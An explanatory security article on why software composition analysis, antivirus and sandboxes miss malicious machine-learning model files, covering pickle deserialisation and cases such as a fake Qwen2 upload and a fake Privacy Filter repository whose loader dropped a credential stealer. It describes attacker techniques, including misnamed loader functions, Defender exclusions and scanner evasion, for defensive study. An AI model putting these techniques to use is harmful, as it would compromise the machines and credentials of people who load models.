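# Why software composition analysis and sandboxes miss malicious model files

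## What is in a downloaded model, and how can loading it run code?

A trained machine-learning model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Because training is expensive, most people who need a model download one that somebody else has trained, usually from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosts almost 2.2 million model repositories, according to *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026), a paper on detecting malicious model files.

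A model file stores the model's weights and, in some formats, its structure and other objects. In several common formats, the file also contains instructions that the software loading it carries out, even though the file looks like data and people treat it that way. Someone who publishes a file with harmful instructions (the payload) can run code on the computer of anyone who loads it.

Organisations already have several ways to check outside software. Software composition analysis (SCA) tools list the third-party components in a project and match them against known vulnerabilities and licences. A static scanner inspects a file without running it, typically by searching for the names of functions that attackers use. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a defender runs a file and records its behaviour, often as a list of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating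 system to do things such as open a file, start a process or connect to a network. Each of these methods can miss a malicious model, largely because of what a model repository contains and when its contents run.

### What a repository holds

A model on a hub comes as a repository, a folder of files with a version history. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* (2025), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists the contents as models, metadata, dependencies and documentation. For a language model on Hugging Face, that usually works out to something like this:

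| Part | Typical file | What it holds | Where code comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | `pytorch_model.bin` or `model.safetensors` | The trained numbers, often gigabytes of them | Depends on the file format |
| Configuration | `config.json` | Name of the architecture, number and size of layers, vocabulary size | Plain text, though it can point to a script in the repository |
| Tokenizer files | `tokenizer.json` | The vocabulary, and rules for cutting text into the pieces the model works on | Normally plain text |
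| Loader code | `.py` and `.sh` files | Scripts that build the model, load the weights or run an example | Ordinary programs |
| Dependency list | `requirements.txt` | Packages that the loader code needs | Installing a package can run code |
| Model card | `README.md` | Description, licence, instructions for use | Commands for the user to copy |

Many repositories have only some of these. The weights take up nearly all the space, but a working model also needs a specification of its layers and how they connect. Often a library on the user's machine already contains this as code, and the configuration file supplies only a name and some sizes. For a new or unusual architecture, the publisher may ship the code as Python scripts beside the weights. Some formats store the whole model, including its structure, in the model file.

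A downloaded model nearly always needs code to run, and the file format mostly determines where that code is. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that files holding only weights are less risky to load, but someone still has to distribute the architecture, any custom layers, the preprocessing steps and the dependencies separately, and the user has to trust those instead.

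### When the code runs

Code from a repository can run at three moments. The plainest is when the user runs a script from it. The model card gives a command, the user types it, and a Python or shell script starts with all the permissions the user has. The file format of the weights makes no difference here. (Hugging Face's `transformers` library can also fetch and run a repository's Python files itself, if the user switches on an option called `trust_remote_code`.)

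Code can also run when the user loads the model file. Saving a model turns an object in memory into a series of bytes, a process called serialisation. To load the model, a library reads those bytes and rebuilds the object, which is called deserialisation. A typical PyTorch program does this with a single call to `torch.load()`, which the user expects to return a model. If the file contains harmful instructions, they run during that call, before the user has done anything with the model.

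The last point at which a payload can run is when the model is in use. Loading can produce an object whose payload starts only when the program calls it for a prediction, as it would call any model. Digregorio and colleagues distinguish inference, in which a model processes inputs to produce outputs, from training, in which its weights change. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on new data is training, and a payload could be triggered by either.

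Some malicious models do nothing harmful until they are run. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, loaded and ran 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and recorded the system calls each one made. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Of these, 22 acted during loading and 19 acted only when the model ran, so a defender who only loaded the files in a sandbox would have seen no malicious behavior from almost half of them. Forty-one is a small sample, and the study covered only model files, so it doesn't show how often attackers use the scripts that accompany them.

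### Pickle, a format made of instructions

Nearly all the malicious model files that researchers have found rely on pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format, which can store almost any Python object. JSON, by contrast, has a notation for only a few types of data, such as numbers, text and lists, and a program that reads JSON only has to recognise them. No notation could cover every type of object that Python programmers might invent, so pickle stores the steps for rebuilding the object.

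The source code comments in `pickletools`, Python's module for examining pickles, describe a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine" (quoted here from Android's copy). The machine has a stack, where instructions add and remove objects at the top, and a memo, which stores objects by number so the program can use them again. It runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one called STOP, and the object then on top of the stack is the result. The machine has no instructions for loops, conditions or arithmetic.

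The complex number 1+2j is a good example because it is harmless and pickle has no dedicated instruction for it. In Python's notation, 1 is the real part and 2 is the imaginary part. Saved in pickle's protocol 4, the number becomes a 57-byte program that runs as follows.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| `PROTO 4` | Notes the version of the format | (empty) |
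| `SHORT_BINUNICODE 'builtins'` | Pushes a piece of text | `'builtins'` |
| `SHORT_BINUNICODE 'complex'` | Pushes another | `'builtins'`, `'complex'` |
| `STACK_GLOBAL` | Removes both texts, imports the module `builtins`, finds `complex` in it and pushes that | the function `complex` |
| `BINFLOAT 1.0` | Pushes a number | `complex`, 1.0 |
| `BINFLOAT 2.0` | Pushes another | `complex`, 1.0, 2.0 |
| `TUPLE2` | Bundles the top two items into one | `complex`, (1.0, 2.0) |
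| `REDUCE` | Removes the function and the bundle, calls `complex(1.0, 2.0)` and pushes the answer | 1+2j |
| `STOP` | Ends the program and returns the top item | (empty) |

The table leaves out two kinds of housekeeping instruction, `FRAME` and `MEMOIZE`. `FRAME` marks off a block of bytes so that the reader can fetch it at once, and `MEMOIZE` copies the top item of the stack to the memo. Strictly, `complex` is a class, but calling it works like calling a function. Python's test suite contains the same sequence for the number 3+0j, with only the two numbers changed. Older protocols name the function slightly differently. In the older listing that Chromium keeps, a single `GLOBAL` instruction carries both the module name and the function name, whereas the newer form pushes the two names as strings and then uses `STACK_GLOBAL`. Both forms end by making the call with `REDUCE`.

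The 57 bytes contain the name `complex` but no code for making complex numbers. Pickle treats every function and class this way. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the format stores only the qualified name, so the module has to be available on the computer that loads the file. The designers chose this so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved before the fix. But it also means that an attacker doesn't have to put a harmful program in the file. A name and some arguments are enough if the function is already on the victim's machine, and Python's standard library is on every machine that runs Python.

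The sequence above would also work with functions other than `complex`. `STACK_GLOBAL` imports whatever module and function the two texts name, and `REDUCE` calls that function with whatever arguments are on the stack. Neither checks whether the function has anything to do with building objects. According to Python's documentation, unpickling by default imports any class or function it finds in the data. The documentation includes a short hand-written pickle that calls a function to pass a command to the operating system's shell. That command only prints a greeting, but a destructive command would run the same way.

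A command stored as text in a pickle runs only if the pickle also contains an instruction to call something with it. A code sample in the *Communications of the ACM* article gets this wrong. The sample pickles text containing a destructive command and loads it again, at which point, according to the article, the command runs. Loading would actually just return the text unchanged, because the pickle contains an instruction to push the text but none to call anything with it.

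Pickle allows arbitrary calls because some objects need them. A Python class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and a set of arguments, and pickle writes these into the file as instructions for rebuilding the object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library whose tensor class (a tensor is an array of numbers, the usual container for weights) registers a function that opens a separate file and reads the weights from it when the object is loaded. Such legitimate calls make defense harder, because harmless models also call functions during loading, and some of those functions access the disk. An attacker uses the same method but has it return a different function.

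The documentation for Python's pickle module opens with a warning in bold: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." Early versions of Python had a check meant to stop pickles from calling functions not marked as safe, but the developers removed it in Python 2.3, released in 2003. According to the `pickletools` comments, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that loading untrusted pickles was safe, and no use of the format justified the effort. Code execution on loading is therefore part of how pickle works, and no patch will remove it without also breaking the files that depend on it.

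The pickle machine's lack of loops, conditions and arithmetic gives no protection either, because the functions it calls run in ordinary Python, which has all three. In *Never a dill moment* (2021), the security firm Trail of Bits discusses these missing features and points out that a pickle can sometimes run code without `REDUCE`. When Python imports a module for the first time, it runs the module's top-level code, so an instruction that only imports something can already have effects.

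Ohayon and colleagues name six instructions through which a pickle can run code: `GLOBAL`, `INST`, `NEWOBJ`, `NEWOBJ_EX`, `OBJ` and `REDUCE`. Their list omits `STACK_GLOBAL`, which does the same thing as `GLOBAL` and which current versions of Python write by default, as in the complex number above. Kellas and colleagues include `STACK_GLOBAL` and add `BUILD`, which changes the attributes of an existing object and can call one of its methods in the process. Ordinary files contain many of these instructions, so none is suspicious by itself. Whether a pickle is harmful depends on which function it calls and with what arguments.

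A harmful pickle can also produce a working object. Trail of Bits used its tool, Fickling, to insert a call that printed "Hello World!" into an existing pickle of a short list. Loading the altered file printed the greeting and then returned the original list. The firm also altered a PyTorch model from an official tutorial so that, when loaded, it listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. A user who finds that a downloaded model classifies images as well as described in its model card therefore still doesn't know what else happened during loading.

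Running `python -m pickle` on a pickle file displays its contents by loading the file, which runs any payload inside. Python's documentation recommends `python -m pickletools` for files from untrusted sources because it prints the file's instructions without executing them.

### PyTorch's container

Few people knowingly download a bare pickle. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, saves them in a ZIP archive. The archive contains a pickle file called `data.pkl` and other files that hold the raw numbers of the tensors. The pickle contains the steps for rebuilding the model's tensors, including the shape of each one and which file holds its numbers. Loading the model rebuilds each tensor by calling one of PyTorch's own functions, so an ordinary model with several hundred tensors makes several hundred calls as it loads.

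A file's name is a poor guide to whether it contains a pickle. PyTorch files commonly end in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`, and Ali and Case note that a `.bin` file may be a ZIP archive with a pickle in it, a raw pickle, or an archive in TorchScript, another PyTorch format. A tool has to check the file's first bytes to tell which it is. Outside PyTorch, people who use scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning, save their models with pickle or with joblib, which builds on pickle. NumPy's array files can also contain pickles.

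PyTorch's maintainers recommend saving only the weights. Since version 2.6, `torch.load()` has used a mode called `weights_only` by default, which blocks most functions that a pickle might try to call. Other formats, such as safetensors and GGUF, store the weights without any function calls. Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2026, and a supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's announcement calls it a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models.

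### How much pickle is left

Pickle has nevertheless been hard to get rid of. The most recent dated count comes from Kellas and colleagues, who looked at every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained at least one pickle model. About 21% had only pickle models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Repositories with pickle files accounted for more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and that number was rising.

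Most of those downloads, 1.7 billion a month, were from repositories that offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors, and a repository's download count doesn't show which file people fetched. Repositories with only pickle had a little over 400 million downloads a month, which is a safer estimate of how often people had no choice but to load a pickle. The count is also more than a year and a half old, and the share of popular repositories with pickle may well have fallen since then as safetensors has become more common.

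Other counts use different units, so they don't establish the trend. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, examined 22,834 model files in 4,023 Hugging Face repositories and found that 59% used a format they considered unsafe, a category that includes more than pickle. Ohayon and colleagues report over 1.3 million new pickle files on Hugging Face in two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files, but they draw on earlier studies and don't say which quarters.

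People still use pickle partly out of habit, but also because it comes with Python and can store a whole model, including its custom classes, in one file that another person can load with one line of code. With a weights-only file, the recipient has to get the architecture's code from somewhere else. Kellas and colleagues also mention that people have trouble converting models from one format to another.

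Repositories also usually keep their old files after converting to safetensors. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of the repositories that had adopted safetensors did so through Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool, and that 98.7% of repositories kept their old PyTorch files after using it. Those repositories contain both a safe copy and a risky one, and the user's software determines which one gets loaded.

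### The attacker's position

Ali and Case assume that the attacker can publish models on a public hub but has no prior access to the victim's computer, and Digregorio and colleagues assume much the same. The payload runs only if the victim loads or uses the model, and it then has the same permissions as the victim's process. On a data scientist's workstation, that process can often read login keys, cloud credentials and private datasets, and it can usually open connections to the internet. Attacks that only corrupt a model's predictions, for instance by poisoning its training data, are a separate problem that neither set of assumptions covers.

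Digregorio and colleagues describe how an attacker can disguise the file as a legitimate model and put it on a hub, or send it directly to a victim by email or through shared cloud storage. Downloading only from well-known publishers helps but isn't enough. Ohayon and colleagues cite earlier reports of how an attacker could upload files in a trusted vendor's name with leaked access keys, or take over a repository that people already rely on. They add that a harmless repository may depend on a harmful one.

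Ali and Case also assume that the attacker knows how the hubs' scanners work and can run a malicious file through them before publishing it. Several of these scanners are open-source programs that anyone can install. This advantage seriously weakens every method of inspection, because the attacker can keep changing the file until the scanners pass it and upload only that version, while the defender first sees the file when it arrives.

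Malicious models are rare. Ali and Case confirmed 41 among 105,000 Hugging Face models, roughly one in 2,600, and none among 30,000 on ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, or 10,000 on Kaggle. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August 2026 and found 105 more in 224,164 models. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since their tool detects a model only if it does something harmful while being monitored. However, they class just two of the first 41 as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the rest were tests or demonstrations.

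One of those two shows how little the attacker needs. Somebody uploaded it on 27 March 2026 as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. The weights should have been about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Its pickle consisted of a single call, which connected to the attacker's server and gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. None of the hub's scanners flagged it for three days, during which people downloaded it 108 times.

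## Why does software composition analysis not see a malicious model file?

Software composition analysis (SCA) only checks components against what others have already reported about them. It doesn't examine what a file does when a program loads it, and in many projects the model isn't on the list of components. A company whose developer downloaded the fake Qwen2 model could have run SCA on every build and still got a clean report.

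### The steps of an SCA run

An SCA run begins with the project's records of what it uses. A manifest, such as `requirements.txt` in a Python project, names the packages that the developers chose. A lockfile, such as `package-lock.json` in JavaScript, also gives the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need. Rapid7, a security company, says SCA tools scan both, along with source code and container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Sonatype's *Software Composition Analysis* lists reading manifests as one of three ways to find components.

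The tool turns these files into a list of package names and versions. If a manifest gives only a name or a range of versions, the tool has to work out which version the package manager would install. It then writes each entry in a standard form, such as a package URL. The documentation of Aveloxis, a tool that analyses code repositories, gives the example `pkg:npm/lodash@4.17.20`, which means version 4.17.20 of the package `lodash` from npm, the JavaScript package registry. Aveloxis sends these URLs in batches to OSV.dev, a public vulnerability database. According to Splunk's *The Role of SCA in Software Security*, other tools use the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the CVE list (which gives each publicly reported flaw a number) or a commercial database.

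Records in these databases have matching fields. In March 2025, for example, Python's advisory database, PYSEC (2025), published a record about `picklescan`, a scanner for malicious pickles. Before version 0.0.23, an attacker could hide a pickle from the scanner by altering the headers of a PyTorch archive. The record gives the registry, the package name and the affected versions. If a project's list includes `picklescan` 0.0.22, the SCA tool reports a vulnerability. The tool needs only the name and version because somebody has already found and documented the flaw.

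SCA tools also check licences and write an SBOM, the machine-readable list of components. The two main SBOM formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. TrustedOSS's *Software Composition Analysis (SCA)* recommends CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and SPDX for sharing along the supply chain and answering regulators. The SBOM is most useful when someone discloses a new vulnerability and a team needs to find which of its products contain the affected component.

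### Where the model drops out

A model usually enters a project through a line of code. The call `AutoModel.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")`, for instance, downloads a language model from Hugging Face the first time the program runs. The project's manifest lists `transformers`, the library that provides this function, but not the model.

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang et al., 2025) examined 401 popular open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models and found that only 21.2% documented the models outside the code. The study used copies of the projects from February 2024, so habits may have changed, but the cause remains: models have no widely adopted package manager. With ordinary packages, the package manager installs what the manifest lists, so a program with a missing entry soon fails, but nothing similar keeps a list of models complete.

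To find the models, Yasmin and colleagues had to search the code for known loading functions, then follow the calls back through each program for up to six levels. Sometimes the model's name was in a variable, a settings file or a command-line argument, and they traced those cases by hand. In all, they found 1,059 uses of 381 different models. An SCA tool could automate the easy cases, where the name is fixed in the code. But if the user supplies the name when starting the program, no scan of the source code will find it.

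If the tool finds the model's name, it still needs a version, and Yasmin and colleagues found that projects seldom controlled the versions of their models carefully. A project can pin a Hugging Face model to a specific commit in its repository, and the package URL standard has a format for recording that commit. Even then, the lookup returns nothing unless somebody has filed an advisory about that model.

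A new malicious model file has no vulnerability record for a software composition analysis (SCA) tool to match. A CVE number normally identifies an unintended flaw in a product, which its makers can fix in a later version. A malicious pickle works as its author intended, and there is no fixed version to upgrade to. Researchers can report the file and the model hub can remove it, but neither step necessarily creates a record that an SCA tool would match.

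Some tools identify components by their contents instead of their names. Sonatype's scanner computes hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) for the JavaScript files in an application and checks which ones match an official package. The same technique could recognise an exact copy of a catalogued model. However, neither a new malicious file nor a newly fine-tuned harmless model would match anything in the catalogue. Unknown hashes are therefore too common among models to serve as a warning.

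Scanning the model's own repository may not help much either. Ali and Case found that many models come without a list of the packages they need, so an SCA tool has no manifest to read in those repositories.

Sakshi Grover, a research manager at the market research firm IDC, said that traditional SCA "was designed to inspect dependency manifests, libraries, and container images" and is "far less effective at identifying malicious loader logic". Grover was quoted in CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (11 May 2026), which covered a fake OpenAI repository with its harmful code in a Python script. The comment was therefore about loader code, but the reasoning applies to pickles too. Jaishiv Prakash, an analyst at Gartner, made a similar argument in the same article.

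These are expert opinions, and neither analyst cited a test. Neither Ali and Case nor Ohayon and colleagues included an SCA tool when they compared detection methods, so there is no measured detection rate for SCA on malicious models. The argument against SCA rests on how it works. That is fairly strong evidence here, because a tool can't match a component that is missing from both its list and its database.

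At least one SCA vendor now inspects models too. JFrog, which sells an SCA product called Xray, also makes a model scanner that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports tests of the scanner on models for Keras, another machine-learning library. It marked models with malicious code in a custom layer as unsafe and passed the harmless ones. It also caught a malicious pickle. These were simple cases, with no serious attempt to hide the code. Scanning the contents of a model file is separate from matching package versions, so a company that buys SCA from such a vendor should check whether model scanning is switched on and whether it covers models that a program downloads at run time.

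### A worked example

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes four PyTorch files that one account uploaded to Hugging Face. Two were 495 bytes and a third was 1,583 bytes, far too small for a useful model. Loading one of the 495-byte files with `torch.load()` starts a shell command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it without saving it to disk. The 1,583-byte file contains almost the same script instead of downloading it. The script checks the computer's processor type, downloads a 2.8-megabyte program, makes it executable and starts it.

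That program is a remote access trojan, which lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer and transfer files. Rapid7 identified it as a build of VShell, a tool originally made for authorised security testing. It contacts the attacker through Cloudflare Tunnel, which hides the location of the attacker's server. In the case of the 1,583-byte file, the trojan comes from the same Hugging Face account as the model, so a firewall that lets developers download models from the hub would probably let the trojan through too.

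Take an imaginary project that loads a file like the 1,583-byte one. Its `requirements.txt` pins three packages, and its code downloads the model from the hub and passes it to `torch.load()`. An SCA report on the project would look roughly like this:

| Item | In the report? | What the report gives |
|---|---|---|
| `torch` 2.5.1 | Yes | Licence, and at least one vulnerability, CVE-2025-32434, fixed in 2.6.0 |
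| `numpy` 2.1.3 | Yes | Licence |
| `picklescan` 0.0.22 | Yes | Licence, and at least one vulnerability, PYSEC-2025-21, fixed in 0.0.23 |
| Packages that these three need | Yes, if the tool resolves them | Names, versions, licences, any known vulnerabilities |
| The model file | No | Nothing |
| The script inside the model file | No | Nothing |
| The trojan that the script downloads | No | Nothing |
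| The connection to the attacker's server | No | Nothing |

If the developers copied the model into the project's container image, the tool might record its name and hash, but it would have nothing to match them with. Rapid7 notes that Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files, but that warning is on the hub's web page, and a program that downloads the model automatically doesn't display it.

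Both alerts in the report are worth acting on, and one would help with this file. Version 2.6.0 of PyTorch fixes CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in the restricted loading mode `weights_only`. The upgraded `torch.load()` uses that mode by default, so it would not run the shell command. Upgrading in response to the SCA alert would therefore have protected the project, even though SCA did not detect the malicious file.

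The protection is easy to lose, though. A project that loads complete models, with their custom classes, may already turn the restricted mode off, and a developer who gets an error after the upgrade may turn it off to make the program work again. The project's packages would then be up to date and its report might show no alerts, but a trojan would still start whenever the program loaded its model.

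SCA can also catch malicious packages. A model repository's `requirements.txt` might include a package that an attacker published under a name close to that of a popular one. Once somebody reports the package, an SCA tool with a malware feed can flag it, which the training guide from devopscert202 lists as a feature of more advanced tools. This helps only if a company scans the downloaded repository before anyone installs the listed packages. Attackers may well use both malicious packages and malicious model repositories. According to CSO Online, the security firm HiddenLayer found infrastructure that possibly links the fake OpenAI repository to earlier campaigns with fake packages on npm and PyPI, the Python package registry.

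### Why antivirus does poorly too

Antivirus software does read a model file when told to scan it. Engines such as ClamAV, an open-source program that Cisco maintains, rely largely on signatures. A signature may be the hash of a known malicious file or a byte pattern shared by a family of them. VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files, combines the results of dozens of engines.

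A pickle payload contains very little that a signature can match. The trojan in Rapid7's case is a 2.8-megabyte compiled program, a kind of file that antivirus companies have long written signatures for. The 495-byte model file contains little more than a function name and a command to fetch something from the internet, and plenty of harmless software contains both. Rapid7 published the files' hashes, but they identify only exact copies because any change to a file changes its hash.

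A simple file-size check would have worked better on two of these files. Ali and Case's tool flags any model file smaller than 1 kilobyte as nothing but a payload, which would catch the two 495-byte files. The check would miss the 1,583-byte file and the 10.2-kilobyte fake Qwen2.

Compression can also defeat pattern matching. It changes nearly all of a file's bytes, so a pattern taken from the original no longer matches unless the engine unpacks the file first. An engine may unpack ordinary ZIP files but fail on another type of compression that a model library can open. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the same problem outside the pickle format. An attacker hid a Windows program in two models, and in the second compressed it in a way that left no recognisable file signature.

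Ohayon and colleagues tested ClamAV and VirusTotal on two collections of pickle-based files. The first was their own set of 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. The second came from Kellas and colleagues' PickleBall study and had 82 malicious and 255 harmless files.

| Collection | Method | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 727 Hugging Face files | ClamAV 1.5.1 | 3.8% | 0.15% |
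| 727 Hugging Face files | VirusTotal hash lookup | 7.7% | 0.23% |
| PickleBall files | ClamAV 1.5.1 | 26.8% | 0.85% |
| PickleBall files | VirusTotal hash lookup | 7.7% | 7.2% |

ClamAV's 3.8% is three files out of 79. It rarely raised a false alarm, so its alerts deserve attention, but the absence of an alert is very weak evidence that a file is safe. PickleScan, which examines the functions a pickle imports, flagged about 97% of the malicious files in both collections, but it also flagged every harmless file in the first.

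Ohayon and colleagues got their VirusTotal numbers by looking up each file's hash rather than uploading the file. They counted a file as malicious if at least one engine had flagged it in the past, so a malicious file that nobody had ever submitted counted as a miss even if the engines would have detected it. This is an unfair test of the engines, but a realistic one for a company that checks its downloads by looking up hashes. On the PickleBall files, the lookup flagged harmless models almost as often as malicious ones, so the results would have barely helped a defender tell them apart.

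Ohayon and colleagues put a malicious pickle into several kinds of archive and compressed file, and the existing scanners, including antivirus, detected almost only the plain version. They also tested five malicious files from real incidents, four of them from uploads that ReversingLabs, another security firm, had discovered on Hugging Face. ClamAV and VirusTotal detected none of the five. The paper says ClamAV had flagged the fifth file as suspicious, but doesn't explain why ClamAV missed it in the test.

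Cisco rates its own engine, ClamAV, much more highly. In an announcement with Hugging Face, it said ClamAV can now detect deserialisation risks in `.pt` and `.pkl` files within milliseconds and would scan every public file on the hub. Cisco also called ClamAV the only engine on VirusTotal with a focus on AI risks. If true, this would help explain why the other engines add so little.

The tests don't support the claim about detection. According to Cisco, ClamAV has recognised model files natively since version 1.5. Ohayon and colleagues tested version 1.5.1 but don't say which signatures they used. Cisco updates the signatures separately from the engine, so a newer set might do better. In the tests for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, ClamAV reported "No issue" for every model tested on Hugging Face, including the malicious pickle that JFrog's scanner caught. That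 paper appeared in September 2025, and its tests may predate Cisco's update.

### SBOMs and signatures for models

If SCA misses models because they aren't listed in the software bill of materials (SBOM), one remedy is to list them there. Both main SBOM formats now support this. CycloneDX added a component type for machine-learning models in version 1.5 (2023), with fields for the model's architecture, task, training datasets and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 (2024) has an AI profile with similar fields. An entry can also include the supplier, the licence and a hash of the file.

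Demand for these lists will probably grow. IDC predicted in November 2025 that by 2027, 60% of enterprises deploying agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would require an AI bill of materials, Grover told CSO Online. But to make an accurate list, a person or tool must first find every model in the project, and Yasmin and colleagues' experience suggests that this will be harder than listing packages.

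A complete entry for one of Rapid7's files would give its name, the account that published it, its format and its hash. Even if all of this were correct, the file would still install a trojan. The entry becomes useful once somebody has identified the file as malicious. When Rapid7 published the files' hashes, a company with good records could have searched them and found every product that contained one of the files. Without such records, it would have had to search its disks and download logs.

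Signing deals with a different weakness. A user can't easily tell who made a file or whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher computes a hash of each file in the model and signs the hashes with a private key. Before loading the model, the user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key, and the check fails if even one byte has changed.

Signing would help against impersonation. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* recommends it because users could then verify that a repository came from the organisation it claimed to represent. This works only if the user's software already has the real publisher's key and rejects anything not signed with it. Anyone can create a key, so an attacker can sign a malicious model and produce a valid signature.

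Signing also makes a leaked access key less useful to an attacker, who can upload a file with it but can't sign the file if the publisher keeps the signing key elsewhere. Signing gives no protection if the publisher signs a harmful file by mistake, because the signature covers the whole file, including the payload. This can happen when the publisher repackages a model from another source without inspecting it.

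Companies can use SBOMs and signatures to enforce a list of approved models. Prakash recommends such controls at the point where models enter a company, covering their sources, the approved versions and who has access. Developers could then load only signed copies of models on the list, which would block an unknown 1,583-byte file. But whoever approves a model still has to decide whether it is safe by examining its code and what it does when it runs.

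## How can a malicious loader pass for ordinary inference code?

Ordinary loader code does many of the same things as malware. It downloads files from the internet, writes them to disk, reads settings from the user's environment and sometimes starts other programs. An attacker can build a malicious loader from the same steps, so a reviewer reading it line by line may not find any single line that looks wrong.

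### What ordinary loader code does

Publishers mostly ship custom loading code with models that have new or unusual architectures. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%.

That is a small share, but publishers created 4,898 such repositories in April 2025 alone, and some well-known models, such as DeepSeek-R1, include such Python files. The count relies on a tag and on standard file names, such as those beginning with `modeling_`, so it leaves out repositories whose only code is a script with another name that the user runs manually.

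| Step | Why an ordinary loader does it | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Import files and libraries | To get the functions it needs | Importing a Python file runs its top-level code |
| Download files | To fetch the weights | To fetch a payload |
| Check hashes | To make sure a download is complete | As an innocent name for a function that does something else |
| Read environment variables | To find the user's cache folder or hub access key | To steal keys |
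| Start a process | To compile code for the graphics card | To run system commands |
| Define a model class | To describe the layers | Code in the class runs when the program creates the model |
| Catch errors | To fall back on a slower method if a library is missing | To hide a failed attack |

Some of these steps are much more common than others. Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, which looks for risky habits in Python code, on the custom code they had collected. On Hugging Face it reported 3,803 downloads that lacked an integrity check. A second tool, Semgrep, found 494 uses of `eval`, a function that runs text as code. But shell commands were rare. Bandit's most frequent high-severity finding on the hub OpenCSG was a process started through a shell, which occurred only 35 times in 6,165 repositories. On ModelScope, a similar finding occurred 12 times in 3,193 repositories. A shell command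 in loader code therefore deserves a close look, although a program can also start another program without a shell.

### The Privacy Filter case

The best-documented example is `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face when the AI security company HiddenLayer identified it as malicious on 7 May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the attack from the model card to the final program.

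The repository imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI release. The attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF, but changed the instructions to tell users to clone the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS.

`loader.py` began with decoy code that defined a class called `DummyModel`, made up a dataset and printed fake training output, so a user saw roughly what a real loader might show. Then it called `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, a name that suggests comparing a file's hash with an expected value. The function instead stopped checking web servers' certificates, decoded a web address, fetched a short document from it and passed a command from the document to PowerShell, a Windows command-line program. PowerShell ran in a hidden window, and the script ignored every error, so when the command failed on Linux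 and macOS, the user saw nothing unusual.

On Windows, the command downloaded a batch file that requested administrator rights, downloaded the final program and excluded it from Microsoft Defender scans. The batch file then created a scheduled task with a name like that of Microsoft Edge's updater, used the task to start the program with full system privileges and deleted the task two seconds later.

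The program was a credential stealer of about one megabyte. It collected saved browser passwords and cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for remote servers. It also took screenshots and sent everything to the attacker. It checked for signs that it was in a virtual machine. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it.

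The repository reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says both numbers were almost certainly inflated. The evidence for inflated likes is strong, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two patterns that look auto-generated, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. A script can easily download the same repository thousands of times, but HiddenLayer gives no similar evidence about the downloads, and the number of real victims is unknown.

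Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another account, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. Several of the repositories had the names of well-known model families, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, in their titles. Their loader was nearly identical to the one in the fake Privacy Filter and fetched its command from the same address, but it had a different hash, so blocking one `loader.py` by its hash would not have blocked the other.

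### What a scan could have found

A scan of the weights could not have found this attack, since the malicious code was in a Python script. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) on the repositories they had collected. None reported anything in the code that runs during loading. They hadn't established how much of that code was malicious, so the result isn't a miss rate. They say the scanners found nothing there because these tools mainly inspect serialised model files and don't analyse the rest of the repository.

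A scanner that reads Python could have found the decoy class, the misnamed function and the encoded address, but not the stealer, which was never in the repository. The script instead fetched its command from a remote document, which the attacker could edit at any time. The document might be harmless during a scan and, an hour later, contain a command that starts a stealer, with no new commit on Hugging Face and no change to any file's hash.

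HiddenLayer observed that the batch file varied slightly over time. Because all seven repositories got their command from one address, a single edit there would have changed what all of them did.

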